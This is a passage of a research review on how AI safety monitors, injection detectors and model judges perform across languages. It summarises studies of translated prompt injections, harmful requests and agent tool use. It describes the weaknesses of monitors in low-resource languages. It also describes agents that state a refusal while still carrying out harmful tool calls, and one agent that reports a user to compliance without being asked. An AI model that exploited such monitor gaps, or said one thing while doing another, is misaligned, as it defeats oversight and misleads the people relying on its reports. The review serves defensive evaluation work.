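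*MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) made a closer comparison by machine-translating both the attacks and the surrounding documents from English into Bangla. The F1 score of its detector, based on a small Qwen model, differed by 6.8 points between the two languages. Combining the detector with a classifier based on short sequences of characters reduced the gap to 5.2 points and raised the overall F1 from 89 to 92. A small gap doesn't always mean a detector works well. One detector trained for English had a gap of only 0.2 points because it flagged everything in both languages, and its AUC was 0.52, close to chance.

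They then tested whether the combined detector protected seven language models. When it flagged a document, the software added a warning to the model's instructions. On average, the share of successful attacks fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla. Attacks succeeded less often in Bangla with or without the detector, but the detector reduced them by less. Much of that gap comes from one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Without it, the average reduction would be 6.4 percentage points in English and 4.8 in Bangla. All the attacks came from templates, and machine translation may have weakened some of them or left traces that made them easier to spot.

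Translation can also weaken attacks that work well in English. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) took injections designed to extract a passport number from Gemini 2.0 and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of them, especially the strongest, but some weak ones became more successful, most of all in Chinese. This is to be expected, because an automatic search had tuned the originals against Gemini in English. An attacker who ran the same search in Chinese might do better. The experiment measured how often the injections worked on the model and did not test whether a detector would flag them.

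The only evidence on monitors that read an agent's reasoning is a very small case study. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (Madhusudhanan, 2026) tested the Indian model Sarvam-105B on eight injection scenarios, each in English, Tamil and Tanglish, a mixture of the two. In the 20 runs with readable reasoning, the model ignored the injection 17 times and obeyed it three times. Each time, the reasoning included a statement of what the model would do, which a monitor could have used. But four of the 24 runs produced no readable reasoning, including one in which the attack succeeded, and three successful attacks with readable reasoning are too few to compare languages.

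New benchmarks still don't show how well agent guards work when only the request is translated. *INFUSE* (2026), for example, tests coding agents against 56 injection attacks entirely in English and lists other languages as untested.

Injections collected from real websites suggest that attackers currently use mostly English. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) collects 38,675 pages with injections, 83% of which a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. About 89% of the injections include English. Spanish is next with 1,475, while Turkish has 45 and Swahili and Amharic have none. In 24.4% of cases, the injection and its page share no language, usually because an English injection is on a page in another language.

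A Swahili speaker's agent is therefore much more likely to meet an English injection than a Swahili one, so LinguaGuardBench's combination of a translated request and an English attack is more realistic than it first appears. However, the counts for languages other than English may be too low, because the collection started from pages that an existing classifier or a list of text patterns had flagged, and it would miss injections that those tools couldn't recognise. Chen and colleagues report no detection scores by language, and with only four Turkish injections in the test set, a Turkish score would mean little.

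## Translated harmful requests put to chat models and agents

Most research on safety across languages measures whether a model itself refuses a harmful request. These studies show how much harm a monitor would have to catch in each language, but not whether the monitor would catch it.

Developers still need to know both how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often the monitor misses those cases, because multiplying the two rates gives the share of harmful requests that get past both. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests in English and 50% in Igbo, and a monitor catches 90% of those cases in either language. Then 2% of harmful requests get past both in English and 5% in Igbo. If the monitor catches only 70% in Igbo, 15% get past both in that language.

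### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from under 1% to 79%. Yue Deng and colleagues found that ordinary users of such languages also received more harmful output. Translation alone raised ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers from 0.63% in English to 28.25% in Bengali.

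Developers have begun to publish results for several languages in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, for Claude Opus 4.1 (released in 2025), covers harmful requests in English only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, includes tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. *Section 8*, a summary of that card, reports minimal differences between the seven languages.

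The topic of a request mattered much more than its language. Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time.

This is a large improvement on 2023, but none of the seven languages is low-resource, so the problem Yong and colleagues found may remain.

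### Native speakers test Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. They adapted 172 requests from existing English test sets and wrote the other 228 about Nigerian matters, such as election rumours on WhatsApp. A linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated the requests into Pidgin by hand.

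Two native speakers of each language judged the answers, scoring harm and comprehension separately, so a model could get credit for understanding a request whether or not its answer was safe. The published rates come from 120 answers per model and language, so most of the rates have a margin of error of 5 to 9 percentage points.

Each cell below gives the percentage of requests that the model refused, answered harmfully and understood, in that order.

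| Model | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 13 / 98 | 55 / 6 / 92 | 67 / 12 / 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 18 / 50 | 1 / 41 / 72 | 37 / 23 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 16 / 74 | 0 / 31 / 31 | 36 / 31 / 68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 13 / 99 | 1 / 1 / 8 | 27 / 28 / 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 34 / 82 | 0 / 11 / 8 | 8 / 46 / 50 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 60 / 68 | 0 / 25 / 28 | 4 / 48 / 52 |

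Five of the six models refused almost no requests in Yoruba, but only two of them gave more harmful answers than they did in English. Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to just 1% of Yoruba requests, because it understood only 8% of them. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to more requests than it understood, possibly because it sometimes repeated requests word for word, including any slurs.

GPT-4o mini is the clearest failure in Yoruba. It refused 47% of requests in English but only 1% in Yoruba, and its harmful answers rose from 18% to 41%. Its comprehension scores are harder to interpret. It must have understood more than half of the English requests, but it scored only 50%, probably because the annotators counted many of its refusals as failures to understand.

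Pidgin gives better evidence of a safety gap, because most of the models understood it fairly well. Harmful answers roughly doubled for Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama refused about as often in Pidgin (36%) as in English (38%), so counting only refusals would have missed the increase. Among its other answers, the harmful share rose from 26% in English to 48% in Pidgin.

Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages and did not become more harmful in either Nigerian one. A later model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, appears to do much worse. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that it refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. This comparison is much less reliable because it has only 14 requests per language and software scored the answers by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", so a refusal written in Yoruba could count as compliance.

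The requests also differed in framing. Faruna worded the English ones bluntly but presented the others as folklore, history or the words of a traditional ruler. That framing, rather than the language, may explain some of the fall in refusals.

### Opening a harmful web page

An agent must decide whether to use a tool before it writes its answer, a stage that chat tests lack. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured the tool decision and the answer separately. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would directly help with the harmful task. The model could open the page with a retrieval tool or decline. The researchers instructed it in English to consider first whether the request was appropriate and safe.

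The researchers translated the request into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, and kept the page and its address the same. On average, harmful requests led to a retrieval call 46.9% of the time in English and 67.4% of the time in the other languages. Every model's average was higher in the other languages than in English.

The next table shows the results by model type. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to a retrieval call, then the percentage of answers given after a call that were harmful.

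| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (3–14 billion parameters) | 61.7 / 64.3 | 75.6 / 58.4 | 92.1 / 52.7 |
| Two mid-sized open models (27–31 billion) | 33.1 / 56.0 | 41.0 / 64.2 | 39.9 / 62.8 |
| Four commercial models | 39.1 / 46.5 | 43.7 / 67.2 | 70.9 / 60.7 |

The commercial models, all from 2025, opened the page only slightly more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and Claude Sonnet 4 opened it slightly less often. In the four rarer languages, the rate was 32 percentage points higher than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the page for 39.5% of harmful requests in English and for all of them in Lao and Haitian Creole. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened it for 21.3% in English and 77.4% in Igbo.

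Opening a page is not itself harmful, and a model can still refuse after reading it. But the rate at which the commercial models both opened the page and gave a harmful answer also rose, from 17.7% in English to between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages.

Differences in which requests got through do not fully explain the increase after retrieval. When Nawal and colleagues looked only at requests for which each commercial model had also opened the page in English, the share of harmful answers still rose from 45.2% to between 66.0% and 83.9%.

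Poor translation doesn't explain much of the extra retrieval either. In Igbo, the increase was 27.5 points for all the requests and 23.3 points for only those that passed the strictest automatic check of meaning. No native speaker checked the translated requests.

#### The harmless controls

To test whether the models call tools more often in some languages whatever the request, Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones asking for a summary of a page. The commercial models opened the page for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The gap between harmless and harmful requests therefore shrank from 56.5 points to 22.0, so the models were much worse at telling the two apart in Igbo.

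The controls don't fully explain why more harmful requests reach the tool in Igbo. The models already called tools for 95% of harmless requests, so the controls could hardly have revealed a general tendency to call tools more often in Igbo. The models may have failed to detect the harm, or they may have detected it and been more likely to act anyway.

The pattern also held when the request included no address and the model had to choose a page itself. The four commercial models called the tool for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and 23.9% to 57.9% in the other languages. Excluding calls that didn't pursue the harmful task, the rates were 14.8% in English and 22.2% to 46.0% in the other languages.

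#### Which text has to change language

Translating only the web page did not consistently change how often models opened harmful pages. Translating the agent's instructions and tool descriptions into the user's language, an obvious step for a developer serving that market, raised that rate by 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points in the commercial models.

When the request was in English and the page was translated, requiring the commercial models to answer in the page's language instead of English also raised their rate of harmful answers, from 50.3% to 57.4%. Nearly all of the increase came in Chinese and Hindi, where it averaged 12.3 percentage points. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals when the model had to answer in English.

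These results matter most for a monitor that reads the user's request. Before the agent opens the page, most of the evidence of harm is in that request, and the retrieval call contains little more than a web address. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that translation barely affects the strongest guards, but the user requests in their test were harmless, so the finding may not hold for harmful ones.

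### Harmless answers that aren't refusals

Translated requests led the small open models to make more retrieval calls, but a smaller share of the answers after a call were harmful. Across all requests, harmful answers still became more common in Hindi, Swahili and Haitian Creole, because so many more requests led to a call. Taken alone, the share of harmful answers after a call would suggest that these models are safer in Lao than in English.

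To check whether the models had understood the requests, Nawal and colleagues asked them to summarise each request's goal in English. The small models recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% from requests in the four rarer languages. The larger and commercial models recovered 60.1% to 94.7%.

The researchers then had a language model sort the harmless answers into refusals, failures to produce a usable answer, and answers that looked harmful after all. The table shows some results for translated requests, as percentages of the harmless answers.

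| Language of request | Small open models: refusals | Small open models: failures | Commercial models: refusals | Commercial models: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1 | 23.8 | 90.9 | 5.5 |
| Chinese | 60.8 | 37.5 | 81.6 | 12.9 |
| Hindi | 47.9 | 49.6 | 92.2 | 4.5 |
| Swahili | 43.6 | 54.2 | 82.4 | 12.0 |
| Igbo | 27.3 | 71.1 | 65.6 | 27.8 |
| Lao | 23.3 | 71.2 | 88.2 | 8.2 |

Most of the small models' harmless answers to Igbo and Lao requests were failures, while most of the commercial models' harmless answers were refusals in every language. Requiring the small models to answer in another language had a similar effect. When they had to answer in Chinese and Hindi, 40.0% of their harmless answers were refusals and 51.5% were failures or complaints about the language. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were refusals and 79.2% were failures or complaints about the language.

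The exact shares are uncertain because no person checked the sorting, and a vague answer can be a failure or a deliberate choice not to help. When the researchers stopped counting generic answers as failures, the 51.5% fell to 34.5%. But the comprehension test and the native speakers' scores in Yoruba support the same conclusion.

This kind of safety is temporary. If a developer replaces a small model with one that understands Lao, harmful requests in Lao are more likely to succeed, and the monitor may have more harmful behavior to catch.

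### Unethical workplace requests in five languages

The tests so far used openly dangerous or abusive requests. Bonás and colleagues tested requests that might come up in an office, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men because women take maternity leave. They wrote 108 scenarios in Portuguese and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. Each scenario had a plain version and five that added social pressure, such as urgency or a claim that someone had already approved the request.

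The researchers gave 30 models 21 ordinary tools, such as one for processing job applications, and two system prompts. The "ethical" prompt included an instruction to evaluate requests carefully and refuse harmful ones, and the "neutral" prompt did not. They ran 194,400 trials in total. A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, read each agent's final message and tool calls and decided whether the agent had attempted the harmful action.

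#### Which language gaps survive correction

Bonás and colleagues compared each model's behaviour on the same scenarios in English and in another language, because a few very unsafe models could distort an average over all 30. They ranked the changes by size and tested whether models tended to be more harmful in the other language. Because they made four comparisons with each system prompt, they used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study runs several tests.

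The table shows how many of the 30 models took harmful actions more often than in English, less often, or equally often. A gap is statistically significant if its corrected p-value is below 0.05.

| Language | Ethical prompt: more / less / same | Corrected p | Neutral prompt: more / less / same | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14 / 4 / 12 | 0.006 | 18 / 8 / 4 | 0.035 |
| Portuguese | 14 / 5 / 11 | 0.007 | 13 / 11 / 6 | 0.176 |
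| Spanish | 10 / 8 / 12 | 0.367 | 22 / 4 / 4 | 0.003 |
| Mandarin | 7 / 9 / 14 | 0.459 | 19 / 7 / 4 | 0.159 |

Four of the eight gaps remain statistically significant after correction: Hindi and Portuguese with the ethical prompt, and Hindi and Spanish with the neutral one. The neutral Hindi result is fragile, because its corrected p-value rises to 0.08 when the comparison includes only the 102 scenarios with complete results. The tests were also one-sided and could detect only more harm than in English, so they couldn't have shown that English was significantly less safe than Mandarin.

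The scenarios were originally written in Portuguese, so translation errors can't explain the Portuguese gap. Spanish and Hindi speakers didn't systematically check the translations into their languages, so some of those gaps may come from the wording.

Most ties came from models that took no harmful actions in either language. At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, took harmful actions in 1.2% of English trials and 40.2% of Hindi ones, even with the ethical prompt.

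#### The effect of the system prompt

Changing the system prompt had a larger overall effect than changing the language did in most models. Across all models and languages, harmful actions rose from 2.76% of trials with the ethical prompt to 13.64% with the neutral one. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

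A monitor would therefore have much less to catch when the agent has careful instructions than when the same agent has neutral ones. The set of languages with a measurable gap also changed with the prompt, so a developer who rewrites an agent's system prompt can't assume that earlier results by language still apply.

Here again, models can have low rates of harm because they are unable to do the task, so the researchers paired 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate ones that needed the same tools. The models completed 82.8% of the legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its trials and took no harmful action on the paired requests, so at least one model was both safe and useful in these cases.

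### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Bonás and colleagues found 16,822 cases in which an agent made a substantive tool call, meaning one that could change something and had real content in its arguments. In 86.19% of them, the agent simply complied with the harmful request. In 8.57%, or about 1,440 cases, it made the harmful call even though it also refused or raised an ethical objection. In one case, Qwen3 14B attempted a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal.

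When the researchers replayed these calls in a simulated company, 69% of those that came with a refusal or objection changed the company's records, files or settings.

The behaviour was concentrated in a few models. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout together accounted for about half of the cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls. The rate also varied by language, from 3.19% of substantive calls in Spanish to 16.14% in Mandarin, but nobody checked the labels by hand in either language.

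The overall figure of 8.57% is uncertain because the judge model, o4-mini, made errors. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases without knowing which model had produced them. By these labels, only two thirds of the cases that o4-mini had put in this category belonged there, and it had missed an eighth of the true ones. Adjusting for these errors gives an estimate of 12.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. Two other judge models found the behaviour about as often as o4-mini did on a shared sample, so there is little doubt that it occurs.

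These cases are the most dangerous for a monitor that reads only the agent's messages, because it sees "I can't help with that" and has no reason to intervene, although the agent has already made the call. The judge found such a refusal or objection alongside about 9% of all harmful actions, and 59% of Llama 4 Scout's. Better Mandarin or Hindi wouldn't help the monitor, because it could understand the refusal perfectly and still miss the action.

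Reading only the tool calls can also mislead a monitor, because in another 4% of substantive cases the agent used a tool to do something other than what the user had asked. For example, when a user asked MiniMax M2.7 to delete evidence of a data breach, it reported the request to the compliance department. A monitor that flagged every call following a harmful request would block that report. To distinguish such calls from ones that carry out the harmful request, a monitor needs the request, the agent's message and the contents of the call.

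The earlier studies in English by Cartagena and Teixeira and by Gupta and colleagues found the same split between refusals and actions. Lumen-bench adds that how often this split occurs may depend on the language, so a text-only monitor could look much safer when tested in Spanish than it would be in Mandarin.

### How much of the task is in the user's language

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) compared agents on four benchmarks in English and eleven other languages, including Arabic, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. Three of the benchmarks measure ability at general assistant tasks (GAIA), software repair (SWE-bench) and mathematics (MATH). The fourth, the Agent Security Benchmark, measures how often attacks make an agent misuse its tools. Web pages, code and tools stayed in English, as they often do in real use.

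To compare the benchmarks, the researchers defined the Multilingual Effect as the English score minus the average score in the other eleven languages. They reversed the sign for attacks, where a higher score is worse. Attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% of the time on average in the other languages, so the effect was 14.6 percentage points.

The original tests used a different model for each benchmark, and the researchers later repeated them all with GPT-5 mini. The table gives the Multilingual Effect in percentage points.

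| Benchmark | Original models | GPT-5 mini throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Benchmark | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| GAIA | 12 | 10 |
| SWE-bench | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| MATH | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Hofman and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with the share of the input that is in the user's language. Equations and code stay the same when a task is translated, while a GAIA question is almost entirely ordinary prose. The explanation is plausible, and the agent used for GAIA showed no language gap on the mathematics problems. But the correlation rests on only four benchmarks, which differ in many other ways.

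If it is right, other languages would add less risk for a coding agent's monitor than for the monitor of an agent that handles travel bookings or legal questions. This would fit the small effects that Demirkiran and Ernstberger found when they translated only the request.

The result for attacks is harder to interpret than the others. Hofman and colleagues write that they left the benchmark's adversarial prompts unchanged, but also conclude that direct translations of English attacks were enough to cause unsafe behaviour. The 14.6 points could therefore come from attacks that work better in translation, English attacks that work better when the rest of the task is in another language, or both.

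Translating everything into English before the agent saw it lowered the average attack success rate from 47.3% to 40.4%, closing nearly half the gap. Translation errors may explain part of the remaining gap, although native speakers who checked 2,200 of the translations found that 94.2% preserved the task well enough to answer.

### Harmful tasks pursued over several turns

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) found no consistent increase in harm outside English. They tested three models on harmful AgentHarm tasks in seven languages, using an automated tester that pursued each task over several conversation turns and made repeated attempts.

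For each language, the study estimated a hazard ratio, which compares the chance that the next attempt succeeds with the chance in English. A ratio of 2 means each new attempt was twice as likely to succeed as in English. Of 18 combinations of model and language, 13 showed no clear difference from English. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, and its ratio for Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08. Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu, and its ratio for Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language.

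The agents weren't generally worse at using tools in the less common languages. On harmless tasks, Qwen3-Next scored 79.2 in English and 76.2 in Telugu, and the other two models' scores were similarly steady. Even so, some of Qwen3-Next's apparent safety in Hindi and Telugu came from mistakes. It called the right tools for harmful tasks, but their output often didn't achieve what the tester wanted.

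Talokar and colleagues also measured how much three protections reduced Qwen3-Next's completion of harmful tasks. Two are monitors. OpenAI's moderation service checked the user's messages and the agent's answers, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 checked only the user's messages. The third protection is a safety instruction in the system prompt. The table gives the reduction in the harmful-task score, in percent.

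| Language | OpenAI moderation | Prompt Guard 2 | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.5 | 3.8 | 38.9 |
| Chinese | 12.0 | 2.4 | 38.2 |
| French | 17.2 | 0.3 | 34.8 |
| Ukrainian | 10.8 | 0.4 | 33.3 |
| Hindi | 7.7 | 0.8 | 40.5 |
| Urdu | 7.1 | 0.1 | 38.9 |
| Telugu | 2.4 | 0 | 36.7 |

The moderation service helped about five times as much in English as in Telugu. The figures for single languages are imprecise, but the service helped less in all three South Asian languages than in the other four. The safety instruction worked about equally well in all seven. This suggests that Qwen3-Next could recognise harm in Telugu when told to look for it, while the moderation service mostly could not.

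Neither monitor interfered much with harmless tasks in any language, so a developer who relied on user complaints would not notice that the moderation service did almost nothing to stop harmful requests in Telugu.

### Is English the safest language?

GPT-4 was far safer in English than in low-resource languages in 2023, but English isn't always the safest language, even among major European ones. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) translated about 15,000 risky prompts into four languages and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the models' answers. The table gives the percentage of answers judged unsafe for five of the models.

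| Model | English | German | French | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Mistral Small | 6.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Aya 23 8B | 31.2 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 35.6 | 36.6 |

English was the safest language for Llama 3 8B and the least safe for its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. Requests for propaganda probably explain most of the reversal. Only 55% of Llama 3.1's English answers to them were safe, compared with 93% to 98% in the other languages. On most other topics, its English answers were nearly as safe as those in other languages. A test with fewer requests for propaganda could have ranked the languages differently. Llama Guard 3 may also have missed more harm in some other languages than in English, which would make English look worse by comparison.

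The studies disagree less when compared on similar languages. Nawal and colleagues found their largest increases for commercial models in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, none of which Talokar and colleagues or Bonás and colleagues tested. In Chinese and Hindi, retrieval calls by those models rose by less than 5 points on average, which is closer to the mixed results elsewhere. Rarity can't explain all the differences, because attacks in MAPS were much more successful outside English even though most of its languages are widely written.

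The studies also count different things. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no substantive tool calls in any language in Lumen-bench, which excludes calls that only look something up, such as opening a page. Nawal and colleagues found that the model opened harmful pages for 24.7% of Hindi requests, about as often as in English, but that 63.0% of its answers afterwards were harmful in Hindi, compared with 44.4% in English. A monitor for changes to files might show no language gap for this model, while one for harmful information would show a large one.

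The riskiest languages for an agent are those in which its model understands harmful requests well but refuses them less often. Pidgin is one such language for Qwen3 32B, and Yoruba is one for GPT-4o mini. The developer would have to measure comprehension and refusals on the agent's own model, and repeat the test whenever that model changes, because a list of low-resource languages or a ranking made with another model would not reliably identify the riskiest ones.

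## How far the tests and their judges can be trusted

Comparing a monitor's performance across languages requires test cases that mean the same in each language and a grader that is equally accurate in all of them. Many studies of agents used machine-translated test cases and another model as the grader. A model that reads an agent's run and decides whether it was safe does the same job as a trajectory monitor, so its mistakes are also evidence about monitors.

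### Model judges and people on the same runs

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test that AI institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission ran together. The testers prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Of these, 93 were openly harmful requests about fraud or private data. Another 38 were harmless requests in which the agent would read an injected instruction. The other 25 were harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as a request to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password.

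Two unnamed models acted as agents, a large closed one (A) and a smaller open one (B). Two others acted as judges, a large closed one (C) and a smaller open one that officially supports only English (D). Each judge read the request, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and its final answer. People fluent in each language labelled the same runs.

Agent A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. Agent B passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. The agents did slightly better in English overall, but agent B passed 35% of tasks in French and 24% in English. These rates reflect the agents' ability to use their tools as well as their safety. An agent passed a harmful task only by refusing it, but it failed a harmless one if it refused or couldn't get its tools to work. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution.

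Judge C disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of runs and judge D on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili for most kinds of task. The table gives the more detailed percentage rates that some language teams reported.

| Language | Judge C, fraud | Judge C, data leaks | Judge D, fraud | Judge D, data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 | 20 | 16 | 34 |
| French | 10 | 20 | 14 | 34 |
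| Korean | 9 | 25 | 16 | 28 |
| Hindi | 27 | 25 | 44 | 52 |
| Swahili | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 |
| Mandarin | 34 | 52 | 45 | 65 |

Several of these rates are above the overall ranges. The overall figures leave out runs that people couldn't classify, usually because of a technical failure, while the Mandarin team's figures seem to include them. Mandarin may therefore look worse here than it should.

In one fraud task, the request was to pose as a sales agent and give a customer a payment code. Both agents did so in English and in Telugu, but judge D marked the English version as a failure and the Telugu version as a pass. The Farsi team found similar cases, in which people gave the same verdict in both languages but the judge did not, in 5% of judge C's verdicts and 15% of judge D's.

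### Which mistakes the judges made

The judges were usually more lenient than people. They sometimes misread the task, for example by classing a transfer of money from stolen accounts as harmless. In other runs, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as partial compliance, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. One judge recorded an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent started the task.

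We can use the Japanese team's figures to estimate how many unsafe runs a monitor this lenient would miss. On harmful requests, people passed 49% of one agent's English runs and a judge passed 66%. The judge must therefore have passed at least 32% of the runs that people failed, so a monitor with the same verdicts would have a recall of at most 68%. In Japanese, people passed 44% and the judge 58%, which gives a recall of at most 75%.

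The same judge was far too strict about injected instructions. It passed 26% of that agent's English runs, while people passed 66%, so it failed at least 60% of the runs that people passed. In Farsi, judge C agreed with people on 96% of the injection runs. An average disagreement rate can therefore combine many misses on one kind of task with many false alarms on another.

Some of these errors wouldn't matter in a monitor. The judges also had to decide whether the agent had been helpful and work out which kind of task they were reading, which the test's designers already knew. The human labels are uncertain too. Annotators disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it. Different people labelled each language, so a strict team would make a lenient judge look worse. Both judges were stricter than the Mandarin annotators,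 which could be because the judges were too strict or because the annotators were too lenient.

Chance also affects the results, because each agent attempted each task only once per language. In the exercise's separate cybersecurity tests, two agents attempted each task ten times, and on one of the two benchmarks, about half of the tasks had both successful and failed attempts. When an agent passes a task in English and fails it in Hindi, the difference may therefore be due to chance rather than language.

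But luck can't explain a strongly one-sided pattern. When the Korean team compared matched runs, 50 passed in English but failed in Korean, and only nine did the reverse. The difference must come from the translation, the agents or the annotators.

Judges seem to do much better on chat answers. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, GPT-5.2 gave the same safe-or-unsafe verdict as one human evaluator on 93% of 300 answers in ten languages, and as another on 97%. But the scores for individual languages are hard to trust. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the score was 1.0 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, where the evaluators relied on Google Translate. It was 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese and 0.80 in Thai, where native speakers read the answers. Machine translation may have hidden details that people and the judge would have interpreted differently. With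 only 30 answers per language, one or two verdicts could also account for much of the difference.

The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on which model judges them. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, one Grok model's rate rose from 28.8% to 32.7%. Agreement among GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini was lowest in Javanese (0.66) and highest in Korean (0.80), compared with 0.78 in English.

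### What translation does to a test

Agent tests contain code as well as prose, and the two have to match. If a translator changes a person's name in the request but not in the tool that looks it up, the tool finds nothing. Agents can also cause this mismatch. In one Hindi task of the joint exercise, an agent turned the Hindi names back into English and failed because the tool required an exact match. Another agent kept the names in Hindi and succeeded. The Telugu team had the same problem. Agent A completed only part of the harmful activity in 36% of fraud tasks in Telugu, compared with 14% in English, so a test that counted only completed fraud would make the agent look safer in Telugu than it is.

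The teams also adapted tasks to local conditions. In Hindi, for instance, they replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money. This makes a task more realistic for Hindi speakers, but the Hindi and English versions are no longer the same test.

Translation can also remove the harm from a request. MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful prompts, contains a question about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. In Bengali, it became a question about how to warm up a car. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 4% poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 7%.

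These mistakes matter because researchers usually copy the English label to the translation. A monitor that correctly allows the question about warming up a car is then scored as having missed a harmful request. Other translations keep the subject but change the severity. For example, "Which country could we nuke?" became a question about which country should be allowed to build nuclear weapons.

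Even an accurate translation can read differently from the original. The native speakers judged that 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with unusual results involved a foreign concept or had lost some force. For example, a request for someone's US social security number has no exact equivalent in Bengali. The researchers chose these prompts for their odd results, so the share among ordinary prompts is probably lower.

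Some of MultiJail's faults are in its original English prompts. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as benign or mostly harmless from their wording, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. Yang and colleagues treated every MultiJail prompt as harmful when they tested guards on mixed-language prompts, so some of the misses they counted may have been correct verdicts.

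Translation software can also refuse or soften unsafe test material. Mustafa and Wu (2026) report in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that the developers of SafetyBench, a Chinese and English benchmark, first tried translating with ChatGPT. It refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers, so they switched to Baidu's translation service.

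A translation can be accurate and still be something no native speaker would write. Machine translations tend to be formal and keep traces of English phrasing. According to Mustafa and Wu, IndoSafety found that models which appeared safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese. Human editing helps with accuracy. LinguaSafe, another benchmark, combined machine translation with rewriting by a language model and human correction, which reduced the share of faulty Bengali translations from 71% to 12%. But this process still starts from English, so it can't add kinds of harm that the English material leaves out.

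### What the benchmarks cover

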